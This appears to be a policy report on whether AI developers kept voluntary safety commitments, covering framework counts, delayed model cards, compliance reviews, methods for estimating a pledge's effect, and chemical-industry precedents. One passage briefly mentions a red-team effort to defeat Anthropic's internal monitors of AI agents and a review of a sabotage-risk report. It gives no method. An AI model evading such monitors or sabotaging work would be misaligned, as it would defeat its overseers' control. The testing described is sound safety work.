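Published counts differ partly because people use different denominators. Ten of the original 16 signatories (63%) published a framework, compared with 12 of all 20 (60%). Counts also differ on whether to include IBM and Samsung. IBM summarised its existing AI governance practices, and Samsung published a safety framework for AI that runs on its devices. METR counts neither as a framework for severe risks, which is the right reading of the Seoul text, but an assessor who accepted any safety document would count 14 of the 20.

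Zhipu, now called Z.ai, is a harder case. In late 2025, the Future of Life Institute recorded that the company had published a framework and begun to implement it, but METR did not include the company.

METR includes any company that has published a policy for managing severe risks, but warns that inclusion is not an endorsement of the policy's substance. The Midas Project compared each company with the components of the pledge, and announced on 19 February 2025 that most of the 16 companies, including Mistral, Meta and xAI, had failed to live up to every component. Meta and xAI still meet METR's criterion because both had published something.

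METR's data can also be counted more strictly. Signatories to the Seoul text commit to set thresholds for intolerable risk and, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy a model if they cannot keep its risks below those thresholds. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) records which of the 12 policies contain provisions of this kind. Nine have capability thresholds, nine have conditions for halting deployment, and eight have conditions for halting development. Only six companies appear on all three lists: Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

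The share of signatories that delivered therefore ranges from 30% to 70%, depending on the test. The strict figure is slightly unfair because AGORA's copy of the commitments allows thresholds based on things other than capabilities, such as risk estimates. Neither figure measures the quality of the frameworks, which Stelling and colleagues graded separately.

Frameworks that appear after 2025 are poor evidence about the effect of the Seoul commitments. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* that since 1 January 2026 a California law, SB 53, has required large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework. A large developer that published its first framework in 2026 could have been obeying that law.

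### Gemini 2.5 Pro

On 25 March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an "experimental" model that anyone could use for free. Google said the model beat rival systems on benchmarks by "meaningful margins" but published no model card. On 2 April, a spokesperson told Fortune that Google had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming" (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*). The next day, Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that the model had no card because the release was experimental. By then, according to TIME, Google had made the model available to all of its hundreds of millions of free users.

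Google published the card on 16 April, 22 days after the release. It was six pages long by Fortune's count and eight by TIME's, with a brief section on safety tests and no mention of outside testers. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) promised further reports on dangerous capabilities, including one "coming soon". Kevin Bankston, an adviser at the Center for Democracy and Technology, called the documentation "meager". He suspected that Google had not finished its safety testing, but said it might only be withholding the results until a full release. Google told Kahn and Nolan that any suggestion it had gone back on its commitments was "inaccurate".

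On 28 April, Google added a 17-page update with results from specific evaluations. It now mentioned "third party external testers" but didn't name them.

In the version of 9 May, Google reported that the model had not reached any of its critical capability levels, the points at which it believes a model could pose a significant risk of severe harm without suitable safeguards. But the model had reached an early-warning threshold for help with cyberattacks, and Google was preparing a response that included more frequent testing. A warning like this is a good reason to want a safety report on release day, but people had been using the model for more than a month before Google published the details.

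On 29 August, PauseAI UK, a campaign group, released an open letter in which 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of a "failure to honour" its Seoul commitments. A Google DeepMind spokesperson replied, "We’re fulfilling our public commitments, including the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments", and said that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI, formerly the AI Safety Institute) and other outside testers had checked the model. Google told TIME that the other testers included Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. It also said that it had given AISI the model only after the release on 25 March.

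### Did Google break a commitment?

The accusation that attracted the most attention was that Google published its safety information late. In Seoul, Google had affirmed a commitment to "publicly report model or system capabilities", along with limitations and appropriate uses, but the commitment set no deadline. Google met its literal terms by publishing on 16 April, and would also have met them by publishing in June. The 2023 White House commitment to publish reports on significant new models also lacks a deadline. Most people would assume that a safety report should come out with the product, since that is when users and governments need it, but Google did not explicitly promise this.

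Clause I does set a deadline, since signatories commit to assess risks before they deploy a model. PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* accuses Google of violating the spirit of this clause, on the grounds that the first report came almost a month late and left out external testing. Google says it tested the model before release, but the tests it named to Fortune were development evaluations and assurance evaluations, which the model card treats as separate from the evaluations for critical capabilities. Google's answer therefore doesn't show whether it had finished the critical capability evaluations, the most important tests, by 25 March.

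Google gives a partial defence in the model card. It sets its early-warning thresholds well below the critical levels, so that when one model stays under a threshold, Google can assume that models built before the next round of tests will stay under the critical level. It wrote that, on this basis, its tests of Gemini 2.0 had given it confidence about Gemini 2.5. The inference was correct, since Gemini 2.5 reached a warning threshold but no critical level. The Seoul text doesn't make clear whether inference from an older model counts as assessing the new one.

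Giving AISI the model late was not clearly a breach either. Under clause I, signatories should consider outside evaluations "as appropriate", which leaves the decision largely to the company. The governments named in the clause are companies' home governments, which for Google means the United States. In April 2025, Google declined to tell Fortune whether the American institute had tested the model.

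The strongest case concerns clause VIII, under which signatories explain how, "if at all", outsiders such as governments are involved in assessing their models' risks. A company could satisfy it by writing that no government had tested the model. Google instead avoided direct questions from reporters in April, and its updated card mentioned outside testers without identifying them. PauseAI calls this an explicit violation. Google could respond that the clause concerns its general process and does not require it to list each model's testers. By late August, five months after the release, it had named four testers to a magazine. If clause VIII applies to individual models, Google breached it for most of those five months.

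The missing names also made the tests harder to judge. Google wrote that it did not run open-ended expert assessments of chemical risks itself, but that its external testers covered chemistry. It reported only its internal results. A reader of the May card would have needed the external testers' findings, or at least their names, to judge how thoroughly anyone had examined the model's help with chemical weapons.

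Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, reports that the parliamentarians wanted Google to define deployment as the point when a model becomes publicly accessible, publish safety reports on a fixed timetable, and name the agencies and outside testers involved, with the dates of their tests. If the Seoul text had contained these three rules, there would have been little to dispute.

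The case is a poor basis for ranking Google against its competitors. PauseAI UK's director told TIME that it focused on Google because Google DeepMind is headquartered in London, and that other companies had apparently violated their commitments too. OpenAI took the same 22 days to publish a safety report for its Deep Research tool in February 2025. It said it would not publish one for GPT-4.1, arguing that the model was "not a frontier model" because OpenAI's reasoning models did better on many benchmarks. The Seoul text supports that argument, since it covers only models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. Yet OpenAI advertised GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, a model whose safety evaluation had found some risks, so the exemption left the public without relevant safety information.

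### How long safety reports took in 2026

The delay in the Gemini case is easy to measure for other releases by counting the days from when the public could first use a model to when its developer first published a safety report. The choice of start date matters because a company that counted from the "preview" version of Gemini 2.5 Pro instead of the "experimental" one would get a much shorter delay for what PauseAI describes as essentially the same model.

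The table covers major releases by five developers in 2026, with Gemini 2.5 Pro for comparison. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), a roundup based on the companies' own announcements, gives the November release dates. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), a newsletter dated 21 July, covers the earlier releases.

| Developer and model | Public release | Safety report | Lag in days | Outside testers named? |
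|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 22 | Not in the card; four named to TIME in August |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 | 9 July 2026 | Date not established | Not established | Not established |
| xAI, Grok 4.5 | By 21 July 2026 | Date not established | Not established | Not established |
| Meta, Muse Spark 1.1 | By 21 July 2026 | Date not established | Not established | Not established |
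| Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November 2026 | By 12 November 2026 | 3 at most | Not established |
| Google, Gemini 4 Carbon | 10 November 2026 | Date not established | Not established | Not established |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November 2026 | By 19 November 2026 | 2 at most | Not established |
| Google, Gemini 4 Neon | 18 November 2026 | Date not established | Not established | Not established |

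The two upper limits come from Mowshowitz's weekly newsletter. *AI #194* (Mowshowitz, 2026) linked to his review of the Fable 5.2 system card on 12 November, so Anthropic must have published the card by then. A week later, *AI #195* announced a forthcoming post on the GPT-6.2 card. Both companies may well have published their cards on release day.

A company may have published a model card even where the entry is "not established". Free Systems' *Model Cards*, an online index, includes GPT-5.6 and later versions of Muse Spark, for example, but an index can't be used to measure the lag unless it records when each card first appeared. An assessor can fill these gaps for future releases by saving the developer's release page on the first day and checking until a card appears. Reconstructing the dates later is much harder, particularly when a company replaces one version of a card with another,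 as Google did.

Two or three days is far better than 22, but the two- and three-day figures come from the companies with the highest overall grades in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), so they can't show that the industry as a whole has become faster. The index also credits OpenAI with "diverse engagement with external testing", but that judgement is about its general practice and does not establish who tested GPT-6.2.

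OpenAI first limited GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners", at the US government's request, to allow time to assess its capabilities before the public had access. An assessor should credit OpenAI with the delay but not attribute it to the Seoul commitments, because a government had asked for it directly.

A company that publishes test results on the day it releases a model must have run those tests beforehand, assuming it reports them honestly. If it publishes three weeks later, it may have tested late, or it may have tested before release and been slow to write up the results. A late report is therefore only weak evidence that the company didn't test before release.

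### Letting an outsider check

Cards and frameworks contain only what a company has decided to publish. In a third-party compliance review, an independent party looks inside the company to check whether it follows its own framework. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) compares ways of conducting these reviews.

The reviewer could be one of the Big Four accounting firms, an organisation that evaluates models, a consultancy, a law firm, or a specialist in auditing AI or computer security. For more thorough reviews, Homewood and colleagues suggest pairing a Big Four firm with an evaluation organisation or with experts in the relevant risks. The pairing makes sense because an accountant may be good at checking whether staff followed a procedure but unable to tell whether a biological-risk test was run properly. Their example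 of an evaluation organisation is METR, where at least one of them works.

What a review can establish depends on what the reviewer sees. Suppose that Firm A's framework requires a biological-risk test on every new model and a safety officer's approval before release. Homewood and colleagues distinguish four kinds of information, which would support different conclusions about Firm A:

| Information | Examples | What it could show about Firm A |
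|---|---|---|
| Structural | Public documents, organisation charts | The post of safety officer exists |
| Procedural | Internal reports, system documentation | Firm A has instructions for the test and a written result |
| Operational | Staff interviews, outside inquiries | Staff followed the instructions, and the officer felt able to refuse |
| Technical | Codebases, monitoring systems | Firm A tested the same version that it released |

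In the "minimalist" review that Homewood and colleagues describe, a Big Four firm sees only structural information, and the company then announces that a review took place. The company could truthfully say it had been independently reviewed, even though nobody had checked whether it ran any tests. In the "comprehensive" version, reviewers use all four kinds of information every 12 months and follow a detailed list of controls. The company publishes a summary and delays certain actions until it complies in key areas.

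Even a comprehensive review establishes only whether a company follows its framework. Judging whether the framework would keep people safe requires what Homewood and colleagues call an adequacy review. Staff may also withhold information in interviews, and a review that wrongly finds a company compliant could create false confidence.

Companies have good reason to be cautious about giving reviewers access. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. In one case, an Amazon Web Services insider noticed a misconfiguration during a compliance review and later used it to reach Capital One's customer data. Developers similarly worry that model weights could be stolen. They can reduce the risk by vetting reviewers, logging every file they open and keeping sensitive documents in a supervised room. These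 precautions cost money, which is a bigger obstacle for small developers than for Google or OpenAI.

Homewood and colleagues expect reviews to increase compliance as well as measure it. They cite research showing that employees tend to perform better when they expect an audit, and suggest that staff may tell a reviewer about problems they have kept from senior managers. That evidence comes from other kinds of organisation, but it probably applies at least partly to AI developers.

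By May 2025, Anthropic and G42 had committed to commission compliance reviews. OpenAI had promised third-party audits only of its security controls. As of late 2026, neither Anthropic nor G42 appears to have published a review of its compliance with its whole framework.

Anthropic has come closest. In March 2026, METR published a review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR also reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. Also in March, a METR staff member finished a three-week attempt to defeat some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor AI agents inside the company, and found several new vulnerabilities. This attempt is better evidence of conduct than any document, because an outsider tested the safeguards and reported flaws in them. But each project covered only one report, one section or one set of systems,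 so none could establish whether Anthropic was following the rest of its framework.

More outside checking may follow, both from the auditors under the White House accord and from others. In November 2026, Mowshowitz mentioned new, "somewhat embedded" evaluators at OpenAI.

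## Separating the effect of signing from what firms would have done anyway

A compliance review can establish that a firm follows its framework, but not whether it does so because it signed. Answering that takes a subtraction. Call the share of indicators that a signatory passes Y₁, and the share it would have passed over the same period without endorsing Y₀. Then:

compliance effect = Y₁ − Y₀

For a firm that signed, an assessor can observe only Y₁, its conduct after signing, and not Y₀, what it would have done over the same period without signing. For a firm that declined to sign, only Y₀ can be observed. Every method of estimating the effect of signing therefore has to guess the missing value, and the accuracy of the estimate depends on the accuracy of that guess.

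### One set of numbers, three answers

In this hypothetical example, six developers sign a pledge and seven do not. An assessor scores all 13 on the same indicators just before the signing and again a year later.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 40% | 60% | +20 points |
| Non-signatories | 30% | 45% | +15 points |

The simplest method compares the signatories before and after they signed. It assumes that they would have stayed at 40% without the pledge, so it estimates the effect as 60 − 40 = 20 points.

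Another method compares signatories with non-signatories after the signing. This gives an effect of 60 − 45 = 15 points, if the signatories would have scored 45% without signing, as the non-signatories did.

Difference-in-differences combines the two. It assumes that, without signing, the signatories would have improved from 40% to 55%, the same 15-point gain as the non-signatories. The effect is then 60 − 55 = 5 points.

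The three cases use the same data and arithmetic and differ only in the guess about Y₀, which changes the answer by a factor of four. A government promoting its pledge could truthfully say that signatories had improved by 20 points.

### Comparing signatories with their own past

A before-and-after comparison mixes the effect of signing with the effects of everything else that happened in the same period. In summer 2026 the Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published or updated fuller safety frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had signed the whole EU Code of Practice, xAI had signed only part of it, and Meta had not signed it. A before-and-after study of Anthropic alone could attribute its fuller framework to the Code, but Meta also produced one without signing.

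The measure itself can also change between the two dates. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators of what they disclose, from training data to whistleblower protection. The average was 41, down from 58 in the edition of May 2024, the month of the Seoul summit. The two averages are not directly comparable, because 55 of the 100 indicators were new, another 36 were derived from older ones, and only nine were unchanged. Many of the revisions made a point harder to earn. The set of companies was also different, and they cooperated less. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's website, 74% of the companies contacted in 2024 agreed to submit a report on themselves, but only 30% did in 2025. Some of the decline was real, since a few companies stopped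 disclosing things they had disclosed before, but it is hard to say how much of the 17-point drop this explains.

An index can cause the change it measures. Securing model weights was one of the White House commitments, but at the end of 2024, Wang and colleagues found no public evidence on it for 11 of the 16 signatories. In 2025, Wan and colleagues found that 8 of their 13 companies disclosed security measures of this kind. They attribute this apparent improvement to their own index, because some companies disclosed more when asked for information for it.

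Most of these problems make the effect of signing look larger than it is, but anticipation makes it look smaller. A firm that spends six months negotiating a text may change its practices before it signs, and an assessor who measures change from the signing date will then miss part of the effect. Taking the first score before the talks begin avoids this, but leaves more time for other causes to affect the firm's conduct.

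### Comparing signatories with other firms

Comparing signatories with non-signatories at a single date controls for shared causes such as a new law, but not for selection, since the firms that signed may already have been different. In the invented example, signatories were ten points ahead before anyone signed, so signing cannot explain ten points of the 15-point gap.

There is some evidence that firms already close to meeting the EU Code were more likely to sign it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice* looked for industry precedents for the Code's safety and security measures. For most measures, it found relevant passages in the documents of at least five companies. It warns that these passages don't show legal compliance, but companies that had already written them had less to change when they signed.

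Firms in the comparison group may also have made other pledges. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, has not signed the EU Code, but in December 2024 it and 16 other Chinese companies signed domestic AI safety commitments that the Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes as strongly similar to international ones. A study that treats DeepSeek as a firm without a pledge is therefore comparing one pledge with another. Meta also declined to sign the Code, but it had already signed the White House and Seoul commitments. If these other pledges changed the firms' conduct, the comparison will understate the Code's effect.

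Non-signatories may also copy signatories. Once several large developers publish a certain kind of safety test, customers may start asking every developer for it. Both groups then improve, and the gap between them understates what the framework achieved. This does not bias Y₀, because Y₀ describes a firm that stays out of a framework that others have joined. But the framework could have changed the whole industry even if the effect of signing is close to zero.

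The EU Code adds a further complication because the AI Act binds both signatories and non-signatories. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) explains that a developer that signs and follows the Code gains a presumption that it conforms with the Act. Comparing the two groups therefore mostly means comparing two ways of obeying the same law, and could easily show no difference even if the law had greatly changed both groups' conduct.

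### Parallel trends

Difference-in-differences removes any fixed difference between the groups, such as the signatories' ten-point head start, and any change that affects both groups equally. The remaining difference is the effect of signing only if, without the pledge, the signatories' average would have changed by the same number of points as the non-signatories' did. Data cannot confirm this condition, called the parallel-trends assumption, because we cannot observe what the signatories would have done without signing.

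Earlier scores can make it more or less believable that signatories and non-signatories would have improved equally without the pledge. Suppose that, a year before the pledge, the signatories in the example had scored 30% and the non-signatories 25%. The signatories would then have gained ten points over that year and the non-signatories five. If that five-point difference in yearly gains would have continued anyway, it accounts for the entire estimate and the pledge had no effect.

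The assumption also depends on the scale. The non-signatories went from 30% to 45%, an increase of 15 points, or half their starting score. If the signatories' score would also have risen by half without the pledge, it would have gone from 40% to 60%, which is where it ended up. The estimated effect of signing is therefore five points if we assume equal point increases and zero if we assume equal proportional increases, and there is no obvious reason to think that safety practices spread by equal points instead of equal proportions. This problem disappears when the groups start at the same level, but an assessor should report both results when they start far apart.

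A firm that already passes 95% of the indicators in a score can improve by at most five percentage points, while one that passes 30% can improve by up to 70. If the highest-scoring firms sign first, a difference-in-differences estimate can show a negative effect of signing merely because those firms had little room to improve.

### Using signing dates and missing duties

When firms sign at different times, an assessor can compare those that have signed with those that will sign later. A later signatory is often a better comparison than a firm that never signs, because it shares the current signatories' willingness to sign.

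Companies joined the White House commitments in three waves, but the timing is of little use for isolating the effect of signing. One test would be whether the July 2023 signatories changed faster during August than the companies that signed in September, but two months is too short to set up a bounty programme or redesign a security system. The third wave was Apple alone. Nobody scored the companies month by month, and the single set of scores from Wang and colleagues can't show when the early signatories gained their lead.

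Even with regular scores, an assessor has to avoid using earlier signatories as the comparison group. Suppose signing raises a firm's score by five points in the year it signs and by another five the year after. One firm signs in 2024 and another in 2025. Both improve by five points in 2025, so comparing their gains that year shows no effect, even though signing raised both scores. Firms also rarely choose when to sign at random. A firm that signs only once its safety policy is ready will appear to improve around its signing date even if signing has no effect.

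Another approach compares how a single firm acts on measures a framework includes and on similar measures the drafters left out. The White House commitment on watermarking covered audio and images but not text. If a company marked its AI-generated images soon after signing but did nothing about AI-generated text, its size, wealth and general attitude to safety cannot explain the difference, because they are the same for both.

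Comparing the duties a pledge includes with similar ones it omits is probably the most useful design when there are few firms, but drafters do not omit duties at random. They tend to include what companies say they can do. Suppose a pledge covers watermarks for pictures but not for text. Watermarks are harder to build into text, so companies might have marked pictures first anyway. A company with a single watermarking team may also move it from text to pictures, and the neglect of text would then inflate the pledge's estimated benefit. An assessor should look for pairs of duties that were about equally difficult and equally far along before the signing, and check that work on the omitted duty didn't slow down afterward.

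### Code signatories in the Transparency Index

No published study appears to use a causal design to estimate the effect of an endorsement on AI developers, although researchers have done this for voluntary programmes in other industries. The study of the White House commitments scored only signatories, so it had no comparison group. Two studies compare developers that signed the EU Code with those that did not, but both cover a single point in time and were done mainly for other purposes.

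Wan and colleagues found that companies that had signed the Code scored 11.2 points higher on the Transparency Index than those that had not. Their company totals average 45.0 for eight signatories and 33.8 for five non-signatories, and most of the gap comes from disclosures about how people use the models. But the researchers believe the Code had not yet affected how much companies disclosed. They and the companies prepared the reports in May and June 2025, before the Code took effect on 2 August, and penalties under the AI Act were another year away. The Act also requires companies to disclose little to the public, as opposed to regulators. Rishi Bommasani, who co-leads the index, helped write the Code, so the team had no obvious motive to play down its influence.

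Companies could correct and add to their entries in August and September, and their scores rose by an average of 9.7 points between the initial and final versions. A signatory could have disclosed something in those weeks because of the Code, but it was also answering detailed questions from its graders, which is a simpler explanation.

If the Code didn't produce the gap, something else did. The table recalculates it from the published totals for different groups of companies.

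| Companies compared | Signatories | Non-signatories | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 13, with xAI as a signatory | 45.0 | 33.8 | 11.2 |
| All 13, with xAI as a non-signatory | 49.4 | 30.5 | 18.9 |
| All except IBM | 37.9 | 33.8 | 4.1 |
| Only the 4 that sell mainly to businesses | 68.7 | 66.0 | 2.7 |
| Only the other 9 | 30.8 | 25.8 | About 5 |
| Only the 7 that prepared their own reports | 56.4 | 48.5 | 7.9 |
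| Only the 6 whose reports the researchers prepared | 26.0 | 24.0 | 2.0 |

Wan and colleagues count xAI as a signatory, but it agreed only to the chapter on safety and security, not the one on transparency. Counting xAI as a non-signatory, which is arguably right for a transparency index, raises the gap to 18.9 points. Removing IBM, which scored 95, cuts it to 4.1. The estimate depends too much on how a single company is treated to support a conclusion about signing.

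The lower rows show two likely reasons for the gap. Companies that sell mainly to businesses disclose far more than the rest, perhaps because their customers take on some of the risk and want to know what they are buying. Three of the four such companies signed. Companies that prepared their own reports scored about twice as high as those that left the work to the researchers, partly because they could include information that wasn't public before. Five of the eight signatories prepared their own, compared with two of the five non-signatories. Within each of these groups, signatories and non-signatories differ much less, though counting xAI as a non-signatory widens the gap of about 5 to 11.6.

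Difference-in-differences would not have fixed the comparison either. Nine of the companies also have scores from 2024. The seven signatories among them lost 2.4 points on average by 2025. Of the two non-signatories, Meta lost 29 points and AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, lost fewer than ten. The average difference between the groups therefore moved 12 to 17 points in the signatories' favor when the Code had hardly begun to operate. With only two non-signatories, this may just reflect what happened at Meta. But a researcher who finds that signatories pulled ahead by 15 points between 2024 and 2026 will have to explain why they had already done so by 2025.

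Wan and colleagues see one sign of the Code's influence in what companies disclose. Google added harmful manipulation, which the Code names as a systemic risk, to the risks in its safety framework. When a distinctive item from one text appears in another, that is better evidence of influence than a higher average, since few other causes would produce the match. This suggests strongly that Google's staff took account of the Code, but it is weaker evidence that signing mattered, because a developer that wanted to satisfy the AI Act without signing might have consulted the same list.

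### Code signatories in MÖVE

*MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026) evaluated 39 language models for use in German public administration. One part of the benchmark measures how well developers document their models, using 21 questions mostly taken from the Code's documentation requirements, with a maximum score of 42. The 18 models from signatories averaged 27.6 and the other 21 averaged 26.3.

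Dalerci and colleagues call the difference marginal and trace it almost entirely to one of the seven domains, which covers acceptable uses and deployment. Signatories scored 63.0% there and non-signatories 46.8%. The signatories in the sample are Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, which sell access to models and need usage policies to control what customers do. Many of the non-signatories are research laboratories, or small groups that adapt other developers' models and release the result. They have less need for such policies, but anyone who releases a model for download has to describe its architecture and how to get it. Non-signatories did better on both of those topics, as well as on training data and energy use:

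| Domain | Signatories | Non-signatories |
|---|---|---|
| Use and deployment | 63.0% | 46.8% |
| Distribution and access | 76.8% | 84.9% |
| Architecture and properties | 93.5% | 100% |
| Training and data | 45.1% | 51.2% |
| Computing and energy | 5.6% | 16.7% |

The signatories' small overall advantage comes from one of the 21 questions, which gives a model two points if its developer has signed the Code and none otherwise. (The published domain percentages are consistent with the overall averages only if the total includes these points.) Without that question, the signatories average 25.6 out of 40, slightly below the non-signatories' 26.3.

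That doesn't mean signing made documentation worse. Of the 18 signatory models, 15 came out before the Code. Their developers could have improved the documentation later, but they had decided most of its content before there was a Code to sign. The two groups also differ in so many other ways that a gap in either direction would be weak evidence about the effect of signing.

Apertus 70B has the highest score in the benchmark, 38. Its developer, Swiss AI, is in the non-signatory group but designed the model with the AI Act in mind. A developer can evidently adopt the Code's practices because of the law, or out of its own convictions, without signing the Code.

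### What thirteen firms can show

Suppose that a future study somehow solved all these problems and needed only to compare the averages of six firms and seven firms. Firms differ for many reasons unrelated to a pledge, and with so few of them, one unusually careful company can move an average a long way. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, meaning that a firm is typically about 15 points from its group's average, the uncertainty in the gap between the two groups (its standard error) is:

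15 × √(1/6 + 1/7) ≈ 8.3 points

To be reasonably confident that a gap is not luck, researchers conventionally require it to be so large that it would occur less than 5% of the time if there were no real difference. With 13 firms, this means about 2.2 standard errors:

2.2 × 8.3 ≈ 18 points

Any gap of less than about 18 points is therefore hard to tell from chance, including the 15-point gap in the invented example. The five-point estimate cannot be distinguished from chance unless the firms' changes vary far less than their scores do.

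The Transparency Index provides a real sample of the same size, with seven signatories and six other companies if xAI is counted as a non-signatory. Scores within the two groups have a standard deviation of about 23 points, which is more than the calculation assumes and raises the threshold from 18 points to 28. The 18.9-point gap between the groups passes the first threshold but not the second. If signing were unrelated to transparency, a gap at least that large would still occur about one time in six.

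Adding indicators or models doesn't help much, because the decision to sign is made by the organisation. MÖVE has 39 models, but they come from 13 organisations, of which four signed and nine did not. Looking at changes in scores instead of levels would help if firms changed by similar amounts, but among the seven signatories with scores for both 2024 and 2025, the changes ranged from a loss of 37 points to a gain of 31.

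If firms' scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, a study would need around 140 firms in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of five points. There are far fewer frontier developers than that, so a study that finds no significant difference is poor evidence that signing has no effect. With six firms in one group and seven in the other, a study would fail to detect a pledge that raised scores by ten points more than three times out of four.

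Researchers have a better chance of isolating the effect of signing if they study a single demanding duty that applies only to signatories. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that the Code requires signatories to undergo independent external evaluations, at least if they can find qualified assessors. In the 2025 index, eight companies did not name any outside party hired to evaluate their models' risks. Four were full or partial signatories (Google, Mistral, Writer and xAI) and four were not (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Meta and Midjourney). Suppose exactly four of the eight named such a party in a later edition. If signing were irrelevant, the chance that those four would be the signatories would be 1 in 70.

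Such a result would be hard to attribute to chance, even with eight companies. Selection could still explain it, and an assessor would have to check that the duty covers all of the companies' models and that the others hadn't hired evaluators without naming them. The index's training-data indicators can serve as a control. The AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training data whether or not they sign the Code, so both groups should improve on those indicators. If signatories improved much more on them as well, the likelier explanation would be that signatories were becoming more open in general.

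## What happened when firms in other industries signed voluntary programmes

Chemical companies, manufacturers and banks have been signing voluntary programmes for decades, and there are enough of them to compare members with non-members, which isn't possible with only 13 AI developers. Several research teams have made this comparison while trying to correct for differences between firms that chose to join and those that didn't. Most found that joining changed little, and in some cases members did worse than similar firms that stayed out.

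### A good name that members share

Much of this research treats a voluntary programme as a club. Potoski and Prakash explain in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (2005) that a club produces a benefit that all its members can enjoy at once and that it can withhold from everyone else. In a voluntary programme, that benefit is a good reputation. A factory that cuts its pollution on its own may save money, but few outsiders will notice. If it does so as a member of a respected programme, customers and regulators can recognise this easily. One plant manager interviewed by Potoski and Prakash reported flying the programme's flag outside the factory.

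Members of a voluntary programme share its reputation, so each can benefit from it while leaving the work to others. In a hypothetical example, membership is worth 10 to a firm when all members follow the rules, 5 when half do, and so on in proportion. Following the rules costs 4, and the programme is so large that one firm's conduct hardly affects its reputation. If everyone else complies, a firm that also complies gains 10 − 4 = 6, while a firm that signs without complying gains 10. Without checks, a firm gains more by signing without complying, whatever the others do, but as more firms do this, membership loses value for all of them.

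Suppose now that an inspector catches and expels a non-complying member with probability *p*, and that a share *q* of the members comply, which makes membership worth 10*q*. Complying gains a firm 10*q* − 4, and only signing gains it (1 − *p*) × 10*q* on average. Complying is better when:

*pq* > 0.4

The inspector needs to catch just over 40% of offenders if all the other members comply, but more than 80% if only half of them do. A programme that has lost credibility therefore needs stricter checks than a new one.

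Weak performers may also have the most to gain from joining. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, describe membership as a kind of insurance, because after an accident a member can claim it was following accepted practice. They also call it a "smoke screen", because a programme makes its members look alike to outsiders. This works only while outsiders can't easily judge a firm's actual conduct.

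More optimistic scholars argue that, even without formal penalties, members can embarrass laggards in private meetings, teach each other better methods and gradually adopt new values. If they are right, firms should improve faster after joining, and the worst firms should improve the most.

### Responsible Care

The US Chemical Manufacturers Association created Responsible Care in October 1989, five years after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of the public with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%, and industry polls showed that most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another.

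Every member of the association had to adopt the programme. It had ten principles and more than 100 management practices, but no targets for results. The code on pollution required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" and let each firm decide how much to reduce, so a company could in principle comply by using less paper in its offices. Members assessed their own progress once a year, and their chief executives signed the results. The association could expel a firm for persistent violations but had never done so.

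King and Lenox studied 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms between 1987 and 1996. There were 130 member firms in 1990 and 160 in 1996. The researchers took emissions from the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal register, and weighted each chemical by its toxicity. They then calculated how much more or less each plant emitted than expected for its size and line of business.

Firms that polluted more than expected were more likely to be members, as were large firms and firms with well-known names. After the programme began, members improved more slowly than non-members by 0.045 units a year on the researchers' scale, a small difference equal to about a ninth of the standard deviation of yearly changes. In a stricter analysis that compared each firm with its own record, the difference was still negative but no longer statistically significant, partly because only firms that joined or left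 during the period could contribute to the estimate. King and Lenox are therefore cautious about claiming that the programme did harm, but more confident that it did not speed up members' improvement.

The whole industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the decade, so a before-and-after comparison would have made Responsible Care look far more effective than a comparison with non-members does. But from 1990, non-members' yearly reductions grew by about 11 percentage points and members' by less than two. King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have done more to change non-members than members, perhaps because it drew outsiders' attention to the firms that hadn't joined.

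Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, used a cleverer correction for selection. A firm joins as a whole, but each of its plants pollutes separately. If local pressure forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey, membership then costs Dow less, so it is more likely to join and bring in its Louisiana plant too. The New Jersey pressure gives Dow no direct reason to pollute less in Louisiana, so the researchers could use this kind of variation to estimate how membership affects plants like the one there. The method fails if a firm that learns to cut pollution at one plant uses the same technique at its others.

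Their data covered 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001. In the raw figures, pollution per employee fell by 11.8% a year at members' plants and 2.6% at non-members'. Members' advantage disappeared once the researchers accounted for selection and for how much each plant already polluted. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of membership ran from a 2% reduction in pollution to a 12% increase. One likely reason is that members started out dirtier, and King and Lenox had found that dirty firms tend to improve faster than clean ones whether or not they join. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's final estimate, from a larger sample of 3,278 plants, was that membership raised toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%.

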